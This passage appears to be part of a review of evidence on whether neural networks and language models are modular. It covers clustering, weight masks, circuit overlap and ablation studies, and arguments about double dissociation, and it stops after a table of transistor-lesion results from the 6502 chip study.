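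In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) tested how much this matters. They trained 270 small networks on MNIST under 30 regularisation settings, dropped the 21 networks that scored below 80 per cent, and analysed the rest alongside 500 untrained networks. They computed eight measures of similarity for every pair of neurons in a layer, four based on how the neurons responded to inputs and four based on how they affected the output or the error. They then searched for the grouping with the highest Q under each measure.

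Measures based on inputs mostly agreed with one another about which neurons belonged together, and so did measures based on effects, but the two families agreed very little with each other. This disagreement existed in the untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly. Researchers who claim that certain neurons form a functional module therefore need to specify which kind of similarity they used. The separation claim concerns effects, because it predicts what will break, but much of the literature groups neurons by what activates them.

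Dropout raised Q more than any other regularisation did, although Lange and colleagues had predicted that it would lower modularity by spreading each function over many neurons. The number of clusters hardly changed. Their explanation is that dropout makes neurons into near-copies of one another, so that a spare is available when one is switched off. Near-copies cluster well because they are so similar. This could also be why dropout widened the gap between Filan and colleagues' networks and shuffled versions of them. If so, some of the best structural scores reflect redundancy rather than a division of labour.

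The study's null model has a weakness acknowledged in the paper. Q subtracts the similarity expected given each neuron's average. This baseline comes from graphs with random links, and it isn't obvious that it is the right model of chance for neurons that behave alike. The untrained networks are a useful second comparison. The study supports functional grouping in a loose sense, but without ablations it can't establish separation.

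### Starting from the function

A more direct approach is to pick a function first and look for the weights that carry it out. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, froze a trained network and learned a mask of ones and zeros that keeps or removes each weight. Training the mask rewards performance on the chosen function and penalises every weight kept. The remaining weights are the candidate module. Removing only those weights from the full network tests whether the function needs them.

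They worked with weights because two functions can pass through the same neuron and still use different weights. They looked for what this report calls separation (different functions use different modules) and reuse (the same function uses the same module wherever it occurs).

In the test of reuse, networks received four numbers and had to output *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, both modulo 100. One adder could compute both sums, but the networks learned addition separately for each, and the masks for the two sums shared few weights. When the experimenters removed the weights for the first sum from a recurrent network (an LSTM), accuracy on that sum fell to 2 per cent, while accuracy on the second stayed at 100. In a feedforward network, the same removal left accuracy at 20 per cent on the first sum and 94 per cent on the second.

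To test whether networks use separate weights for different functions, Csordás and colleagues trained them to add or multiply the same two numbers, depending on an extra input. The two operations shared more weights near the input and output than in the hidden layers. With only the addition weights in place, the feedforward network tended to add when told to multiply. The LSTM tended to give invalid answers, a sign that its two operations were more entangled. They concluded that weight sharing depends more on whether two functions have the same inputs and outputs than on whether they are the same function. They suspect that a standard network finds it hard to send data from different places to one module, because the weights that route the data also transform it.

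The lack of reuse also appeared in harder tasks. The researchers trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves, then learned masks on only some of the command combinations. The masked networks did much worse on the other combinations, although the same rules applied to them. Apparently the full networks had relied on weights specific to particular combinations.

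Their most striking evidence for separation comes from CIFAR-10. They learned one mask on all ten classes as a control, then ten more, each with one class left out. Accuracy dropped sharply on the missing class but barely fell on the others. Without the weights for "airplane", the network tended to misclassify airplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds.

These results call for some caution because a mask trained on nine classes improves if it never predicts the tenth. Training may therefore actively disable that class as well as drop weights it no longer needs. Csordás and colleagues kept the missing class's output weights to prevent the simplest form of this, but earlier layers could still disable the class. Béna and Goodman point out that a learned mask can also extract a working subnetwork from random weights, and they confirmed that their own masks did substantially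 better on trained networks. Csordás and colleagues compared masks with one another over repeated runs but did not use a shuffled network as a null model. Their results support separation between some functions at the level of weights and count against reuse.

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained vision and language models on tasks that combine two subtasks. They used masks to look for a subnetwork that performs one subtask, then ablated it. The model often lost the ability to perform that subtask but kept the other. Because the other subtask serves as a comparison, this comes closer to testing selectivity than any method based on clusters. The results support separation between subtasks in many of the models, but not all.

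### Training networks to be modular

Filan and colleagues tried to get stronger clusters than ordinary training gives. Before training, they gave each neuron one of ten random tags, weakened the connections between neurons with different tags and strengthened the rest. After ordinary training and pruning, the digit networks had an n-cut of 5.75, compared with an average of 9.20 for their shuffled versions, and were no less accurate. The method had much less effect on convolutional networks.

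Another experiment added a training penalty to encourage clusterability directly. Without pruning, the penalty lowered the average n-cut of a small network from 10.02 to 8.93. But shuffled versions of the new networks averaged 8.14, so the penalty had mainly changed the sizes of the weights, and their arrangement was less clusterable than chance. The raw score alone would have made the penalty look successful. With pruning, seven of the ten penalised networks had a lower n-cut than all their shuffled versions, compared with four of ten without the penalty, and test accuracy fell from 93.4 to 89.6 per cent.

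Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks Aids Interpretability*, took up the idea with a loss that discourages interaction between clusters, and extended it to small transformers and language models. They describe the clusters in ordinary pretrained models as highly enmeshed. Models trained with the new loss learned smaller circuits that overlapped less than those in ordinarily trained models. This is evidence that structural modularity and some separation are achievable, and if anything it suggests that models don't usually have them already.

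### Groups of features

Superposition is a reason to distrust any grouping of neurons in a language model, because one neuron can take part in many unrelated features. Researchers can instead build a graph of sparse-autoencoder features, linking those that tend to fire on the same text.

Features can also fire together by chance. Two unrelated features that each fire in a tenth of passages will both fire in about a hundredth of them. A reasonable null model keeps each feature's firing rate and shuffles the passages in which it fires. Even a large excess over that null may reflect the text more than the model. Web pages about cooking contain quantities, ingredients and instructions, so features for all three will fire together whether or not the model processes them together. Grouping features by when they fire groups them by their inputs, and Lange and colleagues' result is a reason not to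 assume that grouping them by their effects would give the same groups.

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that features that fire together also point in similar directions, far more than they would if the geometry were random. Random geometry is a proper null model for that claim. The features for mathematics and code formed a region of their own, which they liken to a lobe of the brain. These findings are about how a model arranges what it represents, and they fit none of the four senses exactly. They would support separation only if ablating the lobe damaged mathematics and code and left other abilities alone. It is also uncertain whether a second training run of the autoencoder would yield the same features.

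Yu and colleagues, in *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (AAAI 2026), returned to grouping neurons but dropped the restriction to one layer. Their method jointly divides the neurons of a whole language model into modules and the input texts into matching topics. They report that the modules capture more meaningful information than those from competing methods. But some grouping would also score best in a network with no modules, so this comparison doesn't show that the model is modular. The work bears on functional modularity, but its evidence has the same gap as the evidence for the feature lobes. Finding that a group of neurons is active on legal text doesn't show that the model needs those neurons to process legal text and can process other text without them.

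## Whether language models use separate circuits for separate abilities

Some researchers test functional separation directly by starting from abilities, rather than grouping neurons first and then asking what they do. They choose tasks that require different abilities, find the parts of a language model that matter most for each task, and check whether those parts overlap and whether removing one task's parts harms performance on the others. Several of these studies take their list of abilities from research on the human brain.

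### Language and thought

People process language with a dedicated network of brain areas. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) defines formal linguistic competence as the computations within that network, which cover the rules and patterns of a language. Functional competence is the ability to do things with language, such as reasoning or recalling facts. The paper also reviews evidence that the internal activity of language models predicts activity in the human language network, even for new sentences. A model's activity could do this even if the model used the same parts for grammar and arithmetic, so other experiments are needed to test whether those parts are separate.

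In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues applied a brain-imaging tool called a localizer to language models. A localizer compares activity in two conditions, such as reading sentences and reading strings of made-up words, and selects the units that respond much more to the first. Ablating the selected units significantly impaired the models on linguistic tasks. Han, Andreas and colleagues report in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) that AlKhamissi and colleagues got mixed results when they extended the approach to reasoning.

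A localizer chooses units by what activates them, but Lange and colleagues found that neurons with similar inputs often have dissimilar effects. It is therefore essential to ablate the chosen units and compare the result with a baseline. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) describes a follow-up on 16 models, five of which also handle images, that used two baselines, ablating random units and ablating the units least active during the task. If ablating the least active units hurt performance as much as ablating the selected ones, the localizer's ranking would have no causal meaning.

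*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2026) compared circuits for ten formal and functional tasks in five models. The circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with those for functional tasks, as separation predicts. But the formal-task circuits also overlapped little with one another, so the researchers found no single grammar circuit. Cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well one task's circuit performs another task, separated formal from functional tasks more clearly. The researchers suggest that formal tasks may share mechanisms even though their circuits overlap little.

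### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues argue that "functional" is too broad a category, because the human brain has different networks for different kinds of reasoning. They assembled 46 tasks in four domains and matched each domain to a brain network. The language tasks include subject–verb agreement and forming the plural of invented words. Formal reasoning covers arithmetic, logic and short Python programs. Physical reasoning includes deciding whether an object floats or sinks, and social reasoning includes judging how someone feels after winning a competition. They admit that many of these tasks have never been tested in brain studies, so the assignment of tasks to domains is partly a hypothesis.

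They studied six instruction-tuned models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each task is a set of prompt pairs, usually about a thousand, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". For each model, they kept only the pairs where it answered both prompts correctly, and only the tasks where it did so at least 60 per cent of the time (guessing would give 25 per cent). They then used attribution patching to score every MLP neuron at the last token of the prompt, summed the scores over all pairs, and took the top 0.1 per cent as the task's neurons. That is 1,311 neurons in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest.

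The Jaccard index averaged 12.9 per cent across the six models for pairs of tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for pairs in different domains. The gap appeared in every model, and the pairs that overlapped most were largely the same across models.

In the smallest model, each task has 1,311 important neurons. Two tasks from the same domain share roughly 260 of them, and two from different domains share roughly 80, while two random sets of that size would share one or two. So most of a task's important neurons are not shared even with another task in its domain, but tasks in different domains still share far more than chance would predict. The important neurons were concentrated in the middle and later layers, which raises the overlap expected by chance, but that can't account for much of the sixty-fold excess between domains.

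Han and colleagues also used a clustering algorithm to sort the overlaps into four groups. They compared these groups with the four domains using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect match, and got 0.78. This is impressive agreement with a list drawn up from brain research, although they chose the number of groups instead of inferring it from the data.

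Attribution patching only estimates effects, so they also ran ablations on all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks. Removing one task's neurons lowered accuracy on other tasks in its domain by 25.9 points on average, and on tasks in other domains by 2.5 points. The first average leans heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. The domains differ a good deal:

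| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

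Language is the most separate ability. The case for separation is weakest for social reasoning, where the ablation results were not statistically significant (p = 0.074 for the effect of ablating its neurons on other domains, and p = 0.146 for the effect of ablating other domains' neurons on it).

### What the ablations and the shuffling tested

Han and colleagues chose each task's neurons using all of that task's items, then ablated those neurons and measured the damage on other tasks. They left out the case where a task's neurons are ablated and tested on that task itself, which avoids the most obvious circularity. But they didn't split the items within a task, and every task served both as a source of neurons and as a test. Some tasks are also closely related. Eight of the nine arithmetic tasks are four kinds of problem, each written once in symbols and once in words, and three of the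 eight language tasks test whether "this" or "these" agrees with its noun. Han and colleagues mention no preregistration.

Without the own-task ablations, we also can't tell how the 25.9-point loss on neighbouring tasks compares with the loss on the task the neurons were selected for. If the two losses are nearly equal, the domain is the natural unit. If the own-task loss is three times as large, each task has largely its own neurons and shares some with its neighbours.

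To test significance, they shuffled the domain labels among the tasks 10,000 times and recalculated the gap between within-domain and cross-domain values after each shuffle. This tests whether the four domains fit the results better than arbitrary groupings of the same sizes, and for overlap they clearly do (p < 0.0001). The test doesn't use random neurons or a shuffled network, so its null model differs in kind from those in the clustering studies. It also treats each task as a separate observation, including the near-duplicates.

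The ablation method also matters. To test whether the syllogism neurons affect addition, the researchers ran "86 + 15 =" through the model but gave those neurons the values they take on "86 + 16 =". If the neurons help compute the sum, this pushes the model towards the wrong answer, 102. If they are equally active on both prompts, nothing changes, even if addition depends on them. The method therefore detects only neurons whose values differ between the two prompts. It would miss a neuron that every task needs in the same way, whatever the answer.

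In one of the six models, Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues repeated the experiment with mean and zero ablation, which don't have this blind spot. The pattern held, but the damage was much smaller. For formal reasoning, the loss within the domain fell from 32.9 points to 8.0 with mean ablation and 6.2 with zero ablation, compared with less than one point in other domains. But they still used the paired prompts to choose the neurons, so neurons that all tasks need had little chance of entering any of the 46 sets. The results are good evidence that largely separate neurons decide between answers in different domains, but much weaker evidence about whether everything else the model needs for those tasks is separate.

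The separation also weakens as the sets of neurons grow. With the top 0.05 per cent of neurons, overlap was 5.4 times as high within domains as across them, but with the top 5 per cent it was 1.4 times as high. Ablating the top 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B lowered performance by 43.0 points within the domain and 16.6 points outside it. A domain seems to have a distinctive set of neurons at the top of the ranking and to share more neurons with other domains further down.

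### Vocabulary, meaning and GPT-2

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, so their neurons might overlap because the prompts are about similar things. Han and colleagues tested this by clustering the tasks by the similarity of their prompts instead of their neurons. The best of four measures, a sentence-embedding model called SBERT, scored 0.39 on the adjusted Rand index, and a count of shared words scored 0.12, both well below the 0.78 for neurons. They also fitted a regression that predicts neuron overlap from prompt similarity and whether two tasks belong to the same domain. Domain still had a significant effect under every measure, but the effect was much smaller with SBERT (a coefficient of 0.14) than with the other three (0.38 to 0.47). Similarity in meaning therefore probably explains part of the pattern, and a better measure of it might explain more.

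Their other control was GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but fails nearly all the reasoning ones. If the structure came from the datasets or the method, it should appear in GPT-2 too. Han and colleagues report in the main text that the modular architecture did not emerge there, but their supplement shows that overlap in GPT-2 was still 2.67 times as high within domains as across them (p = 0.0003), compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57 and was barely significant. They describe the effect as an order of magnitude weaker than in any large model, but its standardised size was 0.37, compared with a minimum of 0.68 among the large models.

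This comparison makes it unlikely that the datasets alone produce the separation among the three kinds of reasoning. But it can't establish that the separation depends on being able to do the tasks, because GPT-2 differs from the other models in too many ways. The smallest of the others is about 200 times its size, and the top 0.1 per cent of GPT-2's neurons is only about 37 per task, too few to measure overlap precisely. On most reasoning pairs, GPT-2 also ranked the same answer higher for both prompts, so the method had little to trace. A mid-sized model that can do some of the reasoning tasks but not others would be a better control.

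### Arithmetic with and without calculation

Neither control accounts for the form of the answer. Han and colleagues scored neurons just before the model answers, and most of their arithmetic tasks have numerical answers. Neurons that favour particular numbers could contribute to all of those tasks without doing any arithmetic.

In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) designed their tasks with this problem in mind. In the first task, the model calculates "2 * 1 + 3". In the second, it solves the same problem written in words and answers in words. In the third, it spells out the expression without calculating it, and in the fourth, it turns the words back into symbols. In two more, it identifies which part of an expression to calculate first, or which word heads the smallest phrase in a sentence, since linguists have long compared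 the nested structure of arithmetic with that of grammar. Three ordinary language tasks and a set of school word problems bring the total to ten. The researchers used EAP-IG on five models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and kept the top 2.5 per cent of edges between components.

The circuits for calculating in symbols and in words overlapped more than most pairs, but the circuits for calculating and for spelling out expressions did not, even though both tasks start from the same expressions. This suggests that the circuits depend more on the operation than on the symbols in the input.

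A circuit found for one task can also work on another, which makes separate circuits harder to establish. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for symbolic calculation had a faithfulness of 0.60 on its own task. The circuit for spelling out, which was found without any calculation, reached 0.48 on symbolic calculation, or four fifths of that score. Kisako and colleagues attribute this to surplus edges that the fixed cutoff let in. When they instead used the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 on its own task, the transfer shrank and arithmetic and language separated more clearly.

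The paper concludes that arithmetic and linguistic circuits are largely dissociated, but its tables support this better in one direction than in the other. In Qwen3-8B, the calculation circuit was useless for the three ordinary language tasks, with a faithfulness of at most 0.07. But the circuits for those language tasks scored between 0.23 and 0.29 on calculation, which is 38 to 48 per cent of the calculation circuit's own score. The circuit for choosing which part to calculate first scored 0.24 on calculation, no better than the circuit for subject–verb agreement, even though that choice is a natural first step in arithmetic.

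The language circuits presumably contain some general machinery that arithmetic also needs. Kisako and colleagues similarly suggest that a few shared edges may do important routing for several tasks, and they warn that low overlap doesn't necessarily mean independence. The two parsing tasks are clearer evidence of separation, since neither circuit could do the other's task. These tasks didn't reveal a common mechanism for nested structure, though the models may still have one.

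### Consistency against selectivity

A circuit that represents how a model performs a task should be consistent, meaning that the same parts recur across examples of the task, and selective, meaning that removing those parts harms that task more than others. Li and Subramani measured both properties on the same models and found that circuits tended to have only one of the two.

Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a question about the colour of an object, and the easy and hard halves of a science exam called ARC. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they listed the top 10 per cent of units. The task's circuit consisted of the units listed for at least half of the examples. Consistency is the average share of an example's listed units that belong to the task's circuit. To calculate selectivity, they ablated circuits and measured accuracy on 200 separate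 examples. Selectivity is the accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit minus the average accuracy lost by ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

They did all this with two methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP replaces the gradient with a signal designed to conserve the total attribution as it passes back through the layers.

| Unit and method | Consistency (median) | Selectivity gap (mean) |
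|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Component circuits hardly changed from example to example, but ablating another task's circuit harmed performance on a task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit. Neuron circuits were selective, but the neurons shared across examples were only a small fraction of those that mattered on any one example. Mean ablation and zero ablation gave similar results.

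Part of the result for components follows from their size. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so a tenth of the model is about 24. On addition problems, an average of 23.7 of these were MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 MLP blocks in total. The "addition circuit" was therefore nearly every MLP block in the model, and so were the circuits for the other tasks. Zeroing them would severely impair the model on almost any task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits were large enough to include many attention heads as well, but all six tasks still shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. One of the other three was a head that mostly attends to the start-of-text marker, whatever the task.

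To test whether unshared components were selective, Li and Subramani compared circuits in pairs and separately ablated the components unique to each. Ablating these components usually harmed other tasks at least as much as their own. Addition was the exception, losing 95 per cent of its accuracy while other tasks lost 25 per cent. Shared MLP blocks therefore don't fully explain the lack of selectivity.

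The lists of neurons can have low consistency across examples without being random. If each example's list were a random tenth of the neurons, practically no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 lists. Some neurons do recur, and ablating them usually affects the model's behavior. But most of the neurons used for any one example are left out of the task's circuit, so the circuit poorly describes how the model handles that example.

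Li and Subramani repeated the indirect object identification experiment in Gemma 2 2B with sparse-autoencoder features. Ablating the 256 features common to the task's examples left accuracy at 100 per cent, while ablating each example's own top features sharply reduced the probability of the right name. They conclude that the common features encode the sentence template and that the features that pick out the name differ between examples. The model may process a prompt about Mary and one about Frodo in similar steps but use different features for the names.

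Something similar may happen in arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues cite Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". If each heuristic covers only certain numbers, two sums could depend on mostly different neurons, none of which matters for grammar. This would produce high selectivity and low consistency. But the consistency of addition in Gemma 2 2B rose from 4 per cent with neurons to 41 per cent with features, which is some evidence against taking this account too far. Sums that seem to depend on different neurons may largely depend on the same few features. The other tasks showed no comparable jump, and features were otherwise about as selective as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

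Li and Subramani also found that the choice of method could affect the resulting circuit more than the choice of task. Component circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23 when one came from EAP-IG and the other from RelP, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. A researcher who compared an EAP-IG circuit with a published RelP circuit might therefore mistake a difference between methods for a difference between tasks. The pattern was reversed for neuron circuits. The two methods' circuits for one task had an index of 0.16, while circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped, except for the two halves of ARC. Tasks are thus easier to tell apart by their neuron circuits, but the two methods' circuits for a task still have few neurons in common.

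### How far the results can be reconciled

Han and colleagues report modularity, while Li and Subramani report shared, unselective circuits. These findings conflict less than they appear to. Han and colleagues studied neurons, and Li and Subramani also found selectivity when they studied neurons. Li and Subramani's unselective circuits were made of components such as MLP blocks, and two tasks can use the same MLP block without using any of the same neurons.

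The studies still differ in how selective they found neurons to be. In Li and Subramani's tests on Gemma 2 2B, ablating another task's neurons reduced accuracy on addition, the colour question and the two ARC tasks by 26 to 31 per cent, compared with 55 to 100 per cent when each task's own neurons were ablated. In Han and colleagues' models, the loss outside the domain was only 2.5 points. Circuit size probably explains some of the difference. Li and Subramani's neuron circuits in Gemma averaged 2,242 neurons, or 0.9 per cent of the total, nine times the fraction that Han and colleagues used. When Han and colleagues widened their sets to 1 per cent, the loss outside the domain in Qwen2.5-32B rose from about 2 points to about 6. Li and Subramani also set neurons to zero, which disrupts neurons that are equally active on both prompts, whereas Han and colleagues' main method does not change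 those neurons.

Kisako and colleagues studied edges between components and found a fair degree of separation, which seems to contradict the results for components. The choice of model doesn't explain the difference, because both studies included Gemma 2 2B. Both also used EAP-IG, and with that method the model's component circuits had a selectivity gap of only 0.4 points. Yet in Kisako and colleagues' study, the three ordinary language circuits did less for calculation in Gemma 2 2B than in any other model (0.02 to 0.09, compared with 0.41 for the calculation circuit).

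Two circuits can share nodes without sharing edges. Suppose that addition and pronoun agreement both use MLP blocks 10 and 20. When the model adds, block 20 depends on what block 10 wrote. When it makes a pronoun agree, block 20 depends on an attention head in layer 15, and block 10 affects the output by another path. The two circuits then share both blocks but none of these edges. The studies also used different tests. Kisako and colleagues kept one task's circuit and corrupted the rest of the model, which tests whether the circuit is sufficient for another task. Li and Subramani removed the circuit, which tests whether the model can do another task without it. A block that every task needs but that doesn't determine any answer by itself would look shared in the second test but not in the first.

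Selectivity among neurons doesn't require a large model. Li and Subramani found it in all five of their models, which have two to four billion parameters. It also didn't grow steadily with size across Han and colleagues' six models. The ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap was 3.5 at 24 billion parameters, 4.8 and 5.9 in the two models with 32 billion, and 4.3 at 123 billion. Li and Subramani suggest that a larger model might have enough capacity for circuits that are both consistent and selective. But nobody in this group of studies measured component circuits in a model of more than eight billion parameters, so the effect of size on the results for components is unknown.

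The choice of tasks matters most for claims about whole domains. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle found little overlap among formal language tasks, whereas Han and colleagues found that language tasks share neurons. Most of Han and colleagues' language tasks concern agreement or word endings, so they are more alike than the label "language" suggests. The two groups may also be using different standards. An index of 9.9 per cent is ten times the overlap between language and the other domains, but low enough that many researchers would call it "little overlap". Li and Subramani's tasks can't settle the matter, because only the two halves of ARC are closely related.

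The conflict over consistency remains. Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the items in a task before choosing the top 0.1 per cent. A neuron can get into that set by scoring very high on a few items, and they don't report how often the chosen neurons recur from item to item. Each domain could therefore contain a stable group of neurons that works on every problem, or a large pool of neurons with a different few used for each problem. Both would produce the overlaps and ablation results they found, but only the first is close to what people usually mean by a module.

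### Shared parts and shared algorithms

Overlap between circuits is evidence against separation, but several researchers have welcomed it as evidence of reuse. The best-known example is from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), who studied GPT-2 Medium. As Li and Subramani summarise it, the model reused most of its circuit for indirect object identification in a task about coloured objects, and the two circuits shared 78 per cent of their attention heads. Lan, Torr and Barez (2024) found a common sub-circuit for related sequence-continuation tasks. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) found overlapping circuits for similar operations on strings of text, and could combine circuits to represent more complex operations.

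These researchers take the shared parts as evidence of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani object that two tasks may share a part because every task needs it. Their component circuits for addition and for science questions overlapped heavily, although it is implausible that a model uses the same procedure for both. An overlap of 78 per cent is therefore hard to interpret without the figure for an unrelated task, found by the same method in the same model.

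The objection is weaker against Merullo and colleagues than against studies that count MLP blocks. Most of the sharing that Li and Subramani found was among MLP blocks, and only three of the 672 attention heads in Llama-3.2-3B were in all six circuits. If that holds in GPT-2 Medium, general-purpose heads could account for only a small part of a 78 per cent overlap. The two tasks also share an obvious step, picking the right word from several in the prompt. However, counting shared heads can't establish that they do the same job in both tasks, though patching between the tasks could.

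Combining circuits, as Mondorf and colleagues did, tests more than measuring their overlap does, because the combined circuit has to perform the new operation. The test bears on both whether circuits are reused and whether they are independent. However, string operations are a favourable case, because they are small and well defined, and people already think of them as steps in a program.

Three of Li and Subramani's own tasks give less favourable evidence. The colour question and both halves of ARC are multiple-choice, and their corrupted prompts only change the order of the options, so that a different letter is correct. If the models had one mechanism for turning a chosen option into its letter, the three neuron circuits should share it. The two ARC circuits did overlap, but the colour circuit shared almost no neurons with either. The models may use separate neurons for what looks like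 the same step, much as Csordás and colleagues' small networks learned addition twice. Or the neurons that produce the letter may vary so much between examples that none appears in half of them, which a neuron must do to be included in a circuit.

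## Whether selective damage shows that there is a module

Ablation studies of language models suggest that a model can lose much of its arithmetic and keep its grammar. Going from a result like that to a claim about modules takes an argument:

1. Ablating group A harms task 1 and spares task 2.
2. Ablating group B harms task 2 and spares task 1.
3. So A and B are separate modules, one for each task.

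Experiments can establish the first two lines. The third follows only if nothing other than a pair of modules would produce that pattern. Psychologists have argued about this step for decades, because they used it to draw conclusions from patients with brain damage.

### Double dissociation

One selective impairment, called a single dissociation, is weak evidence for a module. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with a bad knee who can walk normally but can't run. Running demands more of the same knee, so the impairment doesn't show that the body has a separate part for running. This explanation would fail if a second patient could run but not walk. Two patients with opposite impairments form a double dissociation.

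Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, traces the inference from double dissociation to modules to Teuber in 1955. The classic example concerns reading. One patient, KT, could read every regular word and every made-up word, but only 47 per cent of irregular words such as "pint", which breaks the pattern of "mint" and "tint". Another, WB, could read 90 per cent of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Many psychologists concluded that the mind has one module for spelling rules and another for whole words.

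The same two patients' deficits also fit other designs, such as two modules that work one after the other. A single network trained on all the words learns the regular and irregular ones together, and when damaged it makes errors much like KT's. However, Bullinaria's single-route networks could not reproduce WB's pattern, so the one-mechanism account explains only one of the two patients' deficits.

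### The pattern without the modules

In *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut (1995) examined a network that pronounces words by way of their meanings. Letters activate a hidden layer, which activates 98 units for features of meaning, which activate units for sounds through another hidden layer. A set of "clean-up" units exchanges signals with the meaning units and pulls a rough pattern towards the meaning of a known word. The network learned 40 words, some concrete and some abstract.

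Removing connections between the letters and the first hidden layer mainly impaired the network's reading of abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired its reading of concrete words. Patients show both patterns. One read 55 per cent of abstract words and 36 per cent of concrete words, and another read 13 per cent of abstract words and 67 per cent of concrete words.

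No part of the network was reserved for concrete words or for abstract ones. Its designers had given concrete words more features of meaning. McClelland and Lupyan explain in their *Commentary on Thomas* that these extra features let concrete words make better use of the recurrent connections (the loop through the clean-up units) and rely less on the direct path from the letters. Every word used both routes, but in different proportions.

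Bullinaria thinks the dispute is mostly about terminology, since one could call the two damage sites modules. That seems fair, but the argument still fails, because the sites would be modules for reading in letters and for tidying up meanings, not one for abstract words and one for concrete words. The tasks an experimenter compares needn't correspond to the jobs the parts do.

Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment with simpler networks that connected letters to meanings without a hidden layer. They trained ten networks, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections at random. Damage to the connections from letters to meanings usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage some of the 100 copies showed the reverse. Damage to the connections among the meaning units disproportionately harmed only concrete words.

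They count the first result as a double dissociation from a single damage site, because clinical practice requires only one patient of each kind. By that standard, double dissociations are easy to find. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, likewise attribute the apparent double dissociations in a single-mechanism network to the two tails of a bell curve. Researchers who ablate a language model can avoid this problem by damaging the same model many times and reporting the whole distribution of results.

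### Large networks and small ones

In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Bullinaria and Chater (1993) damaged small networks that had learned two tasks, and considered how the effects would scale. According to Bullinaria's later chapter, their fuller 1995 study found that small networks produced convincing double dissociations, but as the networks grew, these became single dissociations, in which rule-following items survived more damage than exceptions did.

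Selective damage can be an artefact of a small network, where a single hidden unit matters too much. An output adds up contributions from many hidden units, some positive and some negative. If one contribution is larger than the total, removing it can flip the output, and which items are affected is largely chance. Bullinaria measured each contribution as a fraction of the total. Many of these fractions exceeded one with 30 hidden units, but very few did with 100. Avoiding the artefact took tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task strictly needed.

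This is mildly encouraging for research on language models, which are much larger than Bullinaria and Chater's networks, so a double dissociation in one is less likely to be an accident of size. But Bullinaria and Chater damaged their networks at random, whereas researchers who study language models usually choose the units with the largest estimated effects. Damaging a few units chosen this way can have a large effect in a network of any size.

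Selective damage can mislead even in a larger network, because practice also protects a skill from damage. Marchman's 1993 model of the English past tense seemed to show that damage affects regular verbs more, but it was trained on irregular verbs up to 15 times as often. Bullinaria varied this ratio in a network with 100 hidden units that learned 200 regular and 20 irregular items. When the irregular items appeared about 30 times as often, light damage mostly destroyed regular items and heavy damage mostly destroyed irregular ones. Bullinaria obtained a full double dissociation in a network with no modules by choosing the right amounts of two kinds of damage (removing hidden units and removing connections).

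That result took careful balancing, so it is a poor general explanation of double dissociations. A more ordinary worry is that a language model's grammar might survive an ablation partly because the model has had more practice at grammar than at arithmetic. Subject–verb agreement occurs in almost every sentence of its training text, while three-digit addition is rare.

### Transistors for Donkey Kong

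The counterexamples so far involve noise, gradual damage or a delicate balance. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) provides one that involves none of these. Jonas and Kording simulated every transistor of the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and games consoles, and studied it with the methods neuroscientists use on brains. Chater and Ganis had tried something similar in 1991 with a simple electrical system.

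Jonas and Kording disabled each of the 3,510 transistors in turn by forcing its input high, so that it stayed on. They then checked whether the system could still draw the first frame of the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game fails | 1,565 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |

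(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip's total.)

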